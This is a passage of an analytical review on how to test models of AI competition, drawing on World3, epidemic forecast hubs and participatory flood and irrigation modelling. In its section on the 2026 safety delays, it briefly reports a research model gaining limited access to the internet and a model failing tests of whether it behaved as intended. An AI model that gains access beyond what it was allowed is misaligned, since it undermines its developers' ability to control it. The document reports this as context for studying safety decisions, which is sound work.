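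The formulas in race models are simple enough to test like this on paper. In Han and colleagues' short race, safe work spreads when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s). As s falls towards 1, unsafe work loses its speed advantage, but the threshold falls only to about 0.67. If s is exactly 1, the two developers tie, and safe work should spread at almost any risk. The threshold jumps because the model gives the whole prize to whoever leads, however small the lead. That assumption may be reasonable for a patent, but it's doubtful for AI companies whose products arrive a few weeks apart.

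Dave and colleagues' formula for the monthly chance of an accident gives zero when safety gets two-thirds of the budget, and a negative number above that unless the program sets a floor. Their simulated companies spent far less than that on safety on average, so the flaw probably had little effect on their results. It would matter to anyone using the simulation to study a company that puts safety first.

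### World3 and the turn that comes later

World3 is the system-dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 bestseller written for the Club of Rome, an international group. It simulates population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In its "standard run", growth continues until resources become scarce. Extracting resources then takes more and more capital, which leaves less for food, health services and new investment, and eventually the population falls. The book presented 12 scenarios, and its authors said none was a prediction.

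Early critics mostly attacked the structure. The economist William Nordhaus complained of measurement without data. Another economist, Robert Solow, objected that World3 had no prices, so scarcity created no incentive to find substitutes. Others showed that small changes to parameters could alter a run considerably. Graham Turner later repeated those runs and found that they still ended in overshoot and collapse. His result answers the objection about parameters but not Solow's about prices, because every run used the same structure.

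Turner also compared three of the scenarios with 30 and then 40 years of data, and the standard run, which ends in collapse, fitted best. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with ten variables and four scenarios from a later version of World3. The last column below shows how often each scenario was the closest fit or tied for it.

| Scenario | What happens later | Closest fits |
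|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Exceptionally fast technological progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| New technology and new social priorities | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

The two best-fitting scenarios lead to very different futures. Herrington explains that the scenarios often hardly diverge before 2020, and in the first three, simulated population is within 6 percent of the real figure. The first two scenarios differ only in their resources, but the comparison can't use resources to tell them apart because Herrington measured the fraction remaining since 1900, and that curve is identical in both.

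Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and used a program to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to better fit eight data series covering up to 50 years. The overall error was 18 percent lower than in the standard run. The recalibrated model still produced a collapse, but most variables peaked somewhat later and higher.

The details make the better fit less reassuring. The program raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 0.75 to an impossible 1.02, and the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than 110. Checking the parameters, part of the first stage of Barlas's sequence, would have caught the impossible share. The error also grew for three of the eight series, including non-renewable resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the new version.

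Nebel and colleagues themselves say that the model's connections are valid only for the rising phase, since people would reorganise the economy during a collapse. Their caution is also right for the simpler reason that the processes that cause a turning point have hardly begun to act before it, so the record contains little information about them.

The same thing could happen with forecasts of AI. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months. In one model, this growth has no limit. In two others, it slows in proportion to how close the company is to a ceiling.

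| Compute as a multiple of today's | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| After 2 years | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| After 4 years | 256 | 204 | 72 |

After a year the models' figures differ by only about 3 percent, which is less than the likely error in any outside estimate of a company's chips. After four years the largest figure is 3.5 times the smallest. Even a perfect fit to the first year would leave the ceiling unknown. Evidence about the ceiling, such as how fast power stations can expand, would help far more than another year of data from the same curve.

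### Asking for several patterns at once

A model can easily match one smooth curve, so *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) recommends that modellers look for several patterns in the real system, preferably at different levels, and require a model to reproduce them all. Many rules may produce any one of these patterns, but far fewer produce the whole set.

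Railsback and Harvey used this method in 2002 to study how trout choose where to feed. They tested three rules in the same agent-based model of a stream. Under the first, each fish went where it would grow fastest. Under the second, it went where it was most likely to survive for the moment. Under the third, it went where it had the best chance of surviving and growing to breeding size over the coming months. They compared the results with six patterns that biologists had observed. For example, trout move to the edges of a stream in floods, and they accept more danger when food is short. Only the third rule reproduced all six patterns. A modeller who had checked just one or two could easily have kept a wrong rule.

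Modellers can weaken this method by picking patterns that suit their model. It helps to list the patterns before building the model, and to check its predictions about things it wasn't designed to reproduce. Grimm and colleagues describe a model of beech forests designed to reproduce the forest's patchwork of young and old stands and its layers of height. The model also gave realistic ages for the canopy trees, though its builders hadn't used those ages to build it.

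For AI companies, a first list could take four patterns from the data already described and add a fifth:

- **The lead changes hands.** Five companies have held it since 2023.
- **Followers stay close**, often less than a year behind.
- **Improvements come in steps**, typically about three months apart at each leading company.
- **Spending on compute grows quickly, and research keeps a large share of it.**
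- **Companies sometimes delay their own work for safety reasons and then resume it.**

Several of the models fail early. Han's race game has a fixed speed for unsafe work, so it can't produce the growth in spending. In the benchmark simulation by Dave and colleagues, one company usually leads and ends with more than half of the market, which is hard to reconcile with five leaders in under four years. The first three patterns are not fully independent, because companies that improve in steps and stay close together will overtake each other. The delays are the most useful addition, since they are the only item on the list that concerns safety.

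### Which models could produce the delays of 2026?

OpenAI held back work three times within a few months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

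On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

To explain these events, a model must include temporary delays that affect one company while others continue, and that can follow an incident or a failed test.

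| Model | Delays that end | One company at a time | Response to an incident or failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single-choice race | No | No | No |
| Race game with copying strategies | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes | No, tied firms pause together | No |
| Gan's agreement between two countries | Yes | No, both pause | No |
| Sytsma's RAND model | No | No | No |
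| AI Safety Camp model | Only through regulation | No | Only to a smooth incident rate |
| Four language models playing their developers | No, each turn is a year | No | No |
| Benchmark simulation | Partly, as cuts in research spending | Yes | To accidents only |

The race game can produce staggered delays, but they are an example of what system-dynamics modellers call right behaviour for the wrong reasons. Suppose A is Conditionally Safe and B uses the strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han added, which starts unsafely and then copies. A works safely in the first round while B doesn't. Each then copies the other, so they swap every round until the race ends. This looks a little like 2026, when one company slowed down and later another did. But the developers in the game are only copying each other, while OpenAI's September pause and shelved release followed trouble inside the company.

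The benchmark simulation comes closest. Its companies read about their recent accidents each month and can cut research in response. But they can't hold back a finished product, and the simulation doesn't include failed internal tests. Adding both features would be a modest change, and it would let researchers study whether companies release now or wait, which is the decision that matters most in a race.

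The delays are weak evidence against the idea that companies race, because short pauses set a company back so little that it could accept one and still care a great deal about winning. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, a laboratory that stops all capability research for the first six weeks reaches the final level of capability only about 15 days late, because its chips keep accumulating and it resumes with more compute. Anthropic's delay is milder, as smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

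At least three rules could explain the delays. Companies might stop when their own tests or incidents alarm them, when a rival has stopped, or when they would lose little by it. OpenAI's September pause and its shelved release fit the first rule best. Anthropic's delay fits the second and third better, since OpenAI had already paused twice and Amodei ruled out an incident. Four decisions at two companies are too few to show which rule is right, and outsiders see only the delays that companies announce or reporters uncover. They do not know how many failed tests led to no delay, which is the number that would best distinguish the first rule from the others.

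Researchers could also write down now what each rule implies for 2027. If companies follow their rivals, other developers should postpone large training runs soon after Anthropic does, even without incidents of their own. If companies respond to their own internal alarms instead, most of those runs should start on time, and the next pause should come after a failed test, whatever Anthropic does in January.

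## What epidemic modelling shows about testing conditional projections

Predictions about whether other companies will follow Anthropic are easy to check, because by the end of 2027 everyone will know what those companies did. Most race models instead make conditional projections, which often assume that nobody intervenes. If somebody does intervene, there is no outcome to compare with the projection. Epidemic modellers had the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they had enough data to partly solve it.

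### The epidemic that nobody allowed

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known projections of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Report 9* used CovidSim, an agent-based model in which virtual people catch the virus from each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The team had adapted CovidSim from a model of pandemic influenza. The main results assume that each case infects 2.4 other people at the start of the epidemic.

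| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart from others | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

The suppression figure depends on how many intensive-care cases the government waits for before it acts. For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths without any measures.

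Britain locked down a week later, and far fewer than 510,000 people died. The projection may have been accurate and the lockdown may have prevented most of the deaths, or the epidemic might never have been that bad even without a lockdown. We can't tell which from the death count, because it comes from a country where people stayed at home. Ferguson and colleagues had called the scenario behind the projection unlikely, since people would probably change their behaviour without orders. Their report also informed British policy, so the projection may have helped to prevent the conditions it assumed.

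A projection of an unregulated AI race, like an epidemic projection that assumes no intervention, can't be tested against the outcome if that assumption fails. Suppose a model gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without regulation, governments then regulate, and no catastrophe follows. Supporters of the model can credit the regulation and critics can say there was never much danger, but the outcome doesn't show who is right. The projection can also become untestable without any new law if companies find it alarming and slow down.

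Researchers can still test some parts of such a projection. Report 9 assumed that 0.9 percent of infected people would die, and researchers could compare that figure with later estimates regardless of what the government did. They could also rerun the simulation with the measures Britain actually took.

### What the critics of CovidSim did and didn't show

The first criticisms were of the program's code. Software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Messy code makes mistakes harder to find, which is a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

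Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulations independently. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes him as concluding that he could reproduce the report's results. This answers the suspicion that the published numbers didn't come from the published program. It does not show that the program is free of errors, because a program with a mistake can give the same wrong answer every time. Chawla, who wrote the Nature story, points out that Eglen also did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy.

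A third group, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, studied the accuracy of the predictions in 2021. They could reproduce the original results exactly in one company's cloud system, but not on a Linux machine. Most of their work used the newer public version of the code, which has 940 input parameters. They identified the 19 that mattered most, gave each a range of plausible values, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

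In the first scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few runs gave five or six times the report's figure. The inputs typically varied by about 20 percent of their average, while projected deaths varied by 61 percent. In the second scenario, which has a more infectious virus and a government that waits longer to act, projected deaths varied by 39 percent. The single published run of this scenario reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model with slightly different inputs could reach that number in under 200.

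Even these wide ranges did not match the recorded deaths well. The first scenario clearly underpredicted them, and the second did better but also started too slowly, probably because the epidemic began earlier than the report assumed. The mismatch combines errors in the scenario with errors in CovidSim, because the researchers took the rules for switching restrictions on and off from Report 9 rather than from what the British government did. They also note that Ferguson and colleagues never claimed that their settings would match the death count of the following months.

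The study is therefore strong evidence that a single run of CovidSim gave far too precise a picture, but much weaker evidence about how well the model describes the spread of a virus. Race models are open to all three kinds of criticism, and answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, publishing clean code that anyone can run would be welcome, but it wouldn't make an assumed risk of catastrophe more accurate.

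### How to score a range

Forecasters who are honest about uncertainty give a range instead of a single number, so a fair score has to reward ranges that are both narrow and right. The interval score does this by adding a penalty to the width of the range:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the range to the outcome, if it falls outside)

Here l and u are the ends of the range, and α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside it. Lower scores are better. Each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 4 points for a 50 percent range, where α is 0.5, and 40 points for a 95 percent range, where α is 0.05.

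Suppose three forecasters give 50 percent ranges for next week's deaths in a small state.

| Range | Score if 50 people die | Score if 30 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 4 | 4 + 4 × 18 = 76 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 |
| 25 to 75 | 50 | 50 |

Confident forecasters score best when they are right and worst when they are wrong, but nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding their uncertainty. Lowering the bottom of a 50 percent range by one death always adds one penalty point, and it removes four whenever the outcome is lower still. The change improves the expected score only if the chance of such a low outcome is above one in four, which is the chance that an honest 50 percent range leaves on each side.

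Epidemic modellers usually give eleven such ranges and a median. The weighted interval score combines them all into one number.

### Forecasts of what will happen

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with a university laboratory in April 2020, avoided the problem of untestable conditions by asking for unconditional forecasts. Teams had to allow for whatever governments and the public might do. Most forecasts covered only the next one to four weeks, which left little time for policy to change.

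Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. They compared 26 individual models with a baseline that carried the latest week's deaths forward, with a range based on past changes. Seventeen of the 26 beat the baseline, while the other nine were more complex but no more accurate. The best model had 37 percent less error than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times the baseline's error.

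The Hub also published a combined forecast, which for most of the period was the median of all the models' forecasts at each level of probability. It had 39 percent less error than the baseline, slightly better than any individual model. It was the best forecast for a given week and place less often than any other model, but its overall error was lowest because it was far wrong less often than the others.

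Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Error was about 76 percent higher at four weeks than at one week, and roughly three to four times as high at 20 weeks for the two teams that forecast that far ahead for every state. AI policy usually needs projections over years, so success at short-term forecasting would not be enough.

### Projections of what would happen if

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made projections further ahead, covering periods of three months to a year. In each round, organisers and public health officials usually chose two uncertainties, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how infectious a new variant would be. They set a high and a low value for each, which made four scenarios, and four to nine teams made projections for all four.

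Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, later scored 14 rounds. They first compared the scenarios' assumptions with what had happened. They discarded the rest of a round once a variant that its scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to reality, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them. This left 31 percent of the combinations of scenario and week. They then scored only those projections, so that most of the remaining error would come from the models and not from the assumptions.

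The scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. One round was obsolete before its release because Omicron appeared while the teams were still working.

| Forecasts of weekly deaths | Forecast Hub, 1 to 4 weeks ahead | Scenario Hub, closest scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast's error compared with a simple baseline | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Outcomes inside the combined forecast's 95% range | 90% | 78% |
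| Outcomes inside a typical individual model's 95% range | 78% | 42% |

The baseline in the first row assumes no change, so it gets worse with every month and becomes easier to beat. Beating it by more at longer horizons therefore does not show that the longer projections were more accurate. The last row is more worrying, because typical teams' ranges missed the outcome more than half the time when they should have missed it one time in twenty. Combining the models corrected much, but not all, of this overconfidence.

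The combined projection also did worse than the baseline in at least one round for each of deaths, cases and hospital admissions, which the averages don't show. It correctly identified only 24 percent of the periods when the epidemic was growing, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

Realistic assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. The teams' scenarios for the Delta variant included a realistic value for how easily it spread, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. For the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were realistic and the projections were accurate. If the models were sound, the scenario closest to reality should have scored best, but in 18 of 42 comparisons it did not. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

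Howerton and colleagues' method chooses the best scenario afterwards, which biases any comparison with ordinary forecasts in the projections' favour, because those forecasts get only one attempt. They suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that occurred, much as Konikow's work on groundwater forecasts would recommend. They also acknowledge that scoring the scenario that happened does not test the difference between two scenarios, such as deaths with and without a vaccine for children. This limit matters even more for policy, because officials often want to know that difference.

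### A protocol for AI models

Modellers of AI competition could adapt the Scenario Hub's method in six steps:

1. **Write the scenarios before the period starts.** Two uncertainties are enough for a first round. For example, the industry's compute could double every six or every twelve months, and governments could limit large training runs or leave them alone.
2. **Choose outcomes that somebody will measure**, such as spending on compute, release dates or scores on a named set of tests. Publish ranges for each outcome in each scenario, and archive the code.
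3. **Define what would make the scenarios obsolete.** The equivalent of an unexpected variant might be a training method that makes compute much less important, or a merger of two leading companies.
4. **Have someone other than the modellers record which scenario occurred**, using rules written in step 1.
5. **Score the matching projections against a naive trend**, then rerun the models with the real conditions to see how much of the error remains.
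6. **Combine the models**, and score the combination as well as each member.

For step 5, a good trend baseline continues the recent growth rate, with a range based on how much that rate has varied. A baseline of no change was reasonable for weekly deaths, which rise and fall, but it would be far too easy to beat for compute that doubles every few months. Suppose a race model gives a 50 percent range of 3.5 to 4.5 times today's level for a company's compute in a year, and the trend gives 2.5 to 5 times. If the company ends up with three times today's compute, the model scores 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the trend scores 2.5. Lower scores are better, so users should ask what the race model adds.

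The method of combining models also matters, because race models disagree about basic mechanisms. If one model gives a range of 40 to 60 days for some delay and another gives 100 to 120, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 70 to 90 days, which neither modeller believes. The Scenario Hub instead averaged the models' probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest values, so the combined projection still includes both possibilities. Its combined projections were more reliable than those made by averaging the ranges.

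Most of the software for running a modelling hub already exists. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes a shared set of tools that new groups can use instead of writing their own code to check, combine and score projections.

### Can anyone test an estimate of two to three days?

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a useful case because the AI Futures Project has already estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, attributes the estimate to the project's modelling and thinks it is slightly too low.

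The source is very probably the AI Futures Model, the project's own simulation of AI progress. Lifland links to its policy explorer, a tool for trying out different policies, beside a related estimate. By that estimate, making companies wait 14 days before using each new AI model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week training delay. It makes sense that the wait has the larger effect, because it would recur with each new model, while the training delay happens once and other research continues.

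Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic may lose much of its position among its rivals in six weeks while the date when somebody builds a dangerous system hardly changes. Testing the estimate requires specifying whether it refers to Anthropic or to the whole industry, and which capabilities count as dangerous.

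The harder problem is that the estimate is the difference between when dangerous capabilities would arrive with the delay and when they would arrive without it. A modeller can get both dates by running the same simulation twice, but in the real world researchers will observe only the date with the delay. Even if they recorded that date perfectly, they could not tell whether the capabilities would otherwise have arrived two days earlier, six weeks earlier or at the same time.

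It is also unclear which scenario is now taking place. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Losing those people could slow capability research more than the delay does. If Anthropic's progress falls behind its trend in 2027, that alone will not show whether the delay or the staff move was responsible.

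The protocol can still test the simulation that produced the estimate. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project could publish projections for two scenarios, one in which training starts in January and one in which it starts in April. Each would include the release date of Anthropic's next major model, its test scores and the company's progress over the following year. An observer would then record when training began, how many staff had moved and how much other research continued, as far as Anthropic discloses it. Accurate projections would make the simulation more credible as a description of AI progress. They would support the figure of two to three days only indirectly, because a simulation can predict progress well and still be wrong about the effect of a delay.

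A rough calculation shows that the release date, or any other single date, could add little to an estimate of a delay's average effect. Suppose the date on which a company reaches a given level of capability typically varies by 30 days around its trend. Measuring the average effect with a typical error of one day would then take about 900 delays, since 30/√900 is 1.

Larger disagreements are a little easier to test. A rival model might predict that the company would reach that level six weeks late. If the company instead reached it exactly when the AI Futures Project's figure implied, and the variation followed a bell curve, the evidence would favour the smaller effect by only about 2.4 to 1. That should shift opinions only slightly.

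Combining models would help less than it did with COVID-19, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Gan's model is an obvious one to combine with the AI Futures Project's, but it takes key inputs from that project, so the two may share errors.

### One history and a few companies

The epidemic hubs could reach firm conclusions because they could check so many predictions against outcomes. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. New death counts came in every week from 50 states, so a model that was accurate in one state by luck could fail in another. The data covered several distinct waves, though the predictions were not millions of independent tests, because the same variants spread through every state.

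AI competition has produced one history so far, with perhaps half a dozen leading companies. Modellers can get more data from it by scoring several outcomes for each company every quarter. Six companies, five outcomes and four quarters would give 120 results a year. Many of these results would be correlated, though, because the companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and copy each other's products. In a year with one surprise, the 120 results might provide little more evidence than a single test.

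Individual decisions also matter more when there are so few actors. One chief executive can make many of the scenarios obsolete by postponing a training run, whereas no single person's choice to stay at home changed the course of the pandemic. Executives read forecasts about their own companies, and may even have commissioned them, so a projection can lead them to act in ways that make it wrong. Cramer and colleagues mention the same feedback for epidemics, where a frightening forecast can change behaviour.

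Measures of AI capability are also less stable than death counts, which mean the same thing from one year to the next even if states report deaths late. A capability test loses its value when the best models approach full marks, and its replacement may not measure quite the same ability. Modellers should therefore name a replacement in advance, or there may be nothing to score the projection's final year against.

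The most serious difference is that AI modellers may not see the event they care about until it is too late to learn from it. Epidemic models did worst when the trend changed, but another wave always gave the teams a chance to improve. A race model might outperform a naive trend forecast for years and still fail to predict when AI begins to speed up its own development. Scoring models only on dramatic changes would not solve this because, as Cramer and colleagues warn, it can reward forecasters who predict such changes all the time.

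## How models are built with the people they represent

The record of AI competition is short, but modellers can also ask the people who make the decisions. An executive at company A knows what happens inside A when company B announces a better product, which can't be learned from a list of release dates. Participatory modelling uses this kind of knowledge, although projects differ greatly in how much of the model they let participants change.

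### From answering questions to changing the model

| What participants do | What they can change | Example at company A |
|---|---|---|
| Supply data | The numbers | An engineer reports how long safety testing takes |
| Review a finished model | Mistakes that the modeller agrees to correct | The engineer points out that the simulated A never delays a release, while the real A does |
| Share in the design and use | The question, the structure and the conclusions | The engineer asks for a model of how A could delay a release without losing customers |

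Zaitsev, Vendel and Delay (2023) note in *Cormas* that in many projects, researchers contact local people only to collect data. *Making Space for People* (2008), from the British research project Understanding Environmental Knowledge Controversies, describes the result in flood modelling. Modellers use residents' memories of where the water reached to tune a general-purpose model, but they don't change its structure, and that structure limits which solutions anyone can try.

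Better data can't fix a model whose structure is wrong. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses an American health-care algorithm that was supposed to find patients with complex needs. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need. Black patients had spent less because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm tended to miss those who were seriously ill. More accurate spending records would not have corrected this error. Martin and colleagues think that Black patients would probably have prevented it if they had helped to define the problem, which is plausible but was not tested.

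### Group model building

In group model building, a facilitator helps a group to develop a system-dynamics model over one or more sessions. Facilitators often follow scripts, which are instructions for short group exercises. Andersen and Richardson, in *Scripts for Group Model Building*, describe scripts that they developed at the University at Albany, and the handbook *Scriptapedia* collects such exercises so that other groups can repeat and study them. A typical project has five steps:

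1. The organisers choose a problem and invite people who see different parts of it.
2. Participants list the important variables and sketch how they hope and fear these will change over time.
3. They draw arrows from causes to effects. A plus sign means that the two variables move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions.
4. The modellers turn the diagram into stocks, flows and equations, and look for numbers.
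5. The group runs the model with different policies and asks for changes.

Suppose a group diagrams what happens when B takes the lead. B's lead puts pressure on A (+), pressure reduces A's safety testing (−), more testing delays A's release (+), and a longer delay increases B's lead (+). A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it counteracts the initial change, so in this diagram A catches up by cutting its tests.

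An engineer from A then says that the last rushed product kept failing and the team spent months on repairs. The group adds a second loop, in which pressure still reduces testing (−), testing reduces failures (−), failures lead to repairs (+), and repairs delay A's next product, which increases B's lead (+). The two minus signs make this loop reinforcing, so cutting tests could leave A further behind. A modeller with only the first diagram could fit its numbers perfectly and still miss this possibility.

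The AI Safety Camp team worked in a similar order, from stories to maps to equations, but its own members wrote the stories. A river-planning project in Baixo Guadiana, Portugal, shows how the work is divided when outsiders take part. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes the project's three workshops, held over nine months. At the first, 57 representatives of local interests defined the problem. Seventeen people attended the second, which produced a stock-and-flow model with 91 variables, and 20 attended the third to discuss policy scenarios.

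Between workshops, the researchers wrote the equations, set the parameter values and ran the validation tests. This saves participants a lot of tedious work but leaves them little say over the numbers. In the RAND model, the assumed strength of a feedback loop can decide whether a lead grows or shrinks, so agreeing on the arrows in a diagram does not mean agreeing on the result. Some participants in a study by Connolly and Doole (2024), *An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams*, also thought the diagrams needed quantitative analysis.

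### Companion modelling

Companion modelling alternates between fieldwork and modelling, and no version of the model is final. Researchers first learn how people such as farmers use a shared resource, then build an agent-based model of that use. They often turn the model into a role-playing game in which people take the agents' places. Few farmers have the time or training to read a program, but they can play by its rules and say which ones are wrong. The researchers then revise the model and return with a new version.

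Cormas, simulation software that French agricultural researchers created in 1997, supports these discussions. A group can view one simulation in several ways at once, for example as a map of grass and a map of water. Users can also go back to an earlier moment, change a decision and run the simulation again.

The early stages of working with participants can decide what the model is about. Zaitsev and colleagues spent 40 days in the Ferlo region of Senegal and held 45 interviews before building a simulation. People told them about declining trust between villages, conflicts with nomadic herders and poor management of shared land. The researchers then planned two models, one with animals or herds as agents and one with the institutions that manage the land. A similar study of AI companies might find that the important agents are the research, safety and sales teams within each company, whereas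 most race models treat each company as a single actor.

### The irrigation game in Senegal

In *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems*, Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001) wanted to test whether poor coordination among farmers was a cause of the disappointing results of irrigation schemes along the Senegal River. They built SHADOC, an agent-based model in which a pumping station supplies a canal and five smaller watercourses.

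Each plot open to the water gets twice as much as the next open plot downstream. If four plots are open, the last gets one fifteenth of the water in its watercourse. If the top farmer closes their plot, the last farmer's share rises to one seventh. Farmers also need credit before they can plant, and their friendships and social status affect whom they can borrow from. At the end of a bad season, a farmer copies the rules of someone who seems to have done well, much as developers do in Han's race game.

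A full game of SHADOC would have needed about 60 players, each making similar choices more than a hundred times, so Barreteau and colleagues designed a simpler game and wrote a simpler simulation with the same rules. The players drew cards for characteristics such as a farming goal. They sat in one room, which represented the villages, and a board in another room showed the plots. A season had about eight turns, and in each turn a card determined whether a player could go to the board and open or close a plot. Some players also managed the pump, the credit or a watercourse.

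Members of a federation of village associations played first, and the researchers removed a few rules that these players considered unimportant. In later sessions at the irrigation schemes, the farmers found the representation satisfactory. Some made sure the researchers wiped the board before leaving, so that people from other villages couldn't see how they had behaved. But these half-day sessions never got past the second season, so they could not test how a scheme develops over time.

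Ten players from across the valley, including farmers and agricultural advisers, attended a three-day workshop in October 1999. They challenged the importance of social status and flatly rejected the idea that caste affects irrigation. But they agreed that other hierarchies affect who lends money to whom and who works for whom, as the model assumed. Barreteau and colleagues replaced caste with a general hierarchy and let the person running each game choose a suitable example.

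It is hard to tell whether this corrected a mistake or avoided an embarrassing subject. Two local observers suspected that the players, who had not met before, were being politically correct. A presidential election was approaching, and castes no longer officially existed. Players also mostly chose to be hard-working farmers who repay their debts, although real farmers do not always behave this way.

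An AI company executive who plays the game in front of a regulator may test every product thoroughly, even if the company does not. Researchers could run some sessions with staff from a single company and others with a mixed group, then compare their choices. A large difference would be a reason not to base the model's decision rules on either set of choices without other evidence.

The Senegal players reviewed and adjusted a model that the researchers had already built. In the same valley, D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003) tried to involve people earlier in the process by having them design land-use models with as little preparation by the modellers as possible. The group used the models first to agree on a shared picture, then to explore the consequences of different collective choices, and later to test regulations and ways to enforce them.

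### The flood model in Pickering

Residents had more influence in Pickering, a market town in northern England that flooded repeatedly. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood risk, had planned flood walls there, but they were too expensive. University researchers advertised for local people interested in flooding, and the resulting group of residents and scientists met six times between September 2007 and July 2008.

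In *Doing flood risk science differently*, Lane, Odoni and colleagues (2011) call this an experiment in changing the position of scientists. They write that its purpose became as much to create a public that could intervene in a political stalemate as to find a solution. The residents took part as individuals and did not represent any organisation.

Two of the scientists had planned to use CRUM2D, a detailed model of how rain moves through a landscape, to study whether the land could absorb more water. At the second meeting, the group used residents' memories to correct official flood maps and marked places where they would try to reduce flooding. One popular idea was to build many small dams upstream, which CRUM2D couldn't represent.

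The scientists had also written a much simpler program, which simulated an inch of rain falling on wet ground and traced where the water went. They had meant it only as a teaching aid, but now they added "bunds" to it, which are low earth banks with an opening at the base. Water passes through the opening up to a certain rate, and the rest collects behind the bank until it spills over the top. For example, if 10 cubic metres of water arrive every second and the opening lets 6 through, holding back the rest for an hour requires 14,400 cubic metres of storage.

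At the third meeting, the group used laptops to try out bunds of different heights in different places, with rough estimates of the cost. Members worried about what would happen if a bund failed, and whether delaying one river's flood peak would make it coincide with another's. A majority still concluded that upstream storage might reduce flooding at fairly low cost. The scientists then abandoned CRUM2D and developed the simpler model.

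The residents changed the question from how land absorbs water to where people could store it, and this changed the model's structure. They also brought in practical constraints, such as a railway line through the area. An earlier study had tested large reservoirs on a tributary that contributed little to the town's floods, and a resident pointed out the stream that contributed more.

Residents also improved the data. Consultants' reports seemed to conflict with the model's figure for the peak of the 2007 flood. People in the group resolved the conflict because they knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used for the estimates. In Sargent's terms, the residents contributed to both conceptual model validation and data validity.

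For another question, the group used an existing model. Residents suspected that plants and sediment in the river were making floods worse, and their photographs helped the group estimate how rough the channel was. The scientists put these estimates into HEC-RAS, a standard American river model. The group had little reason to build a new model just to give residents a larger role, because the structure of HEC-RAS already suited the question and a large body of research supported the way it represents plants and sediment.

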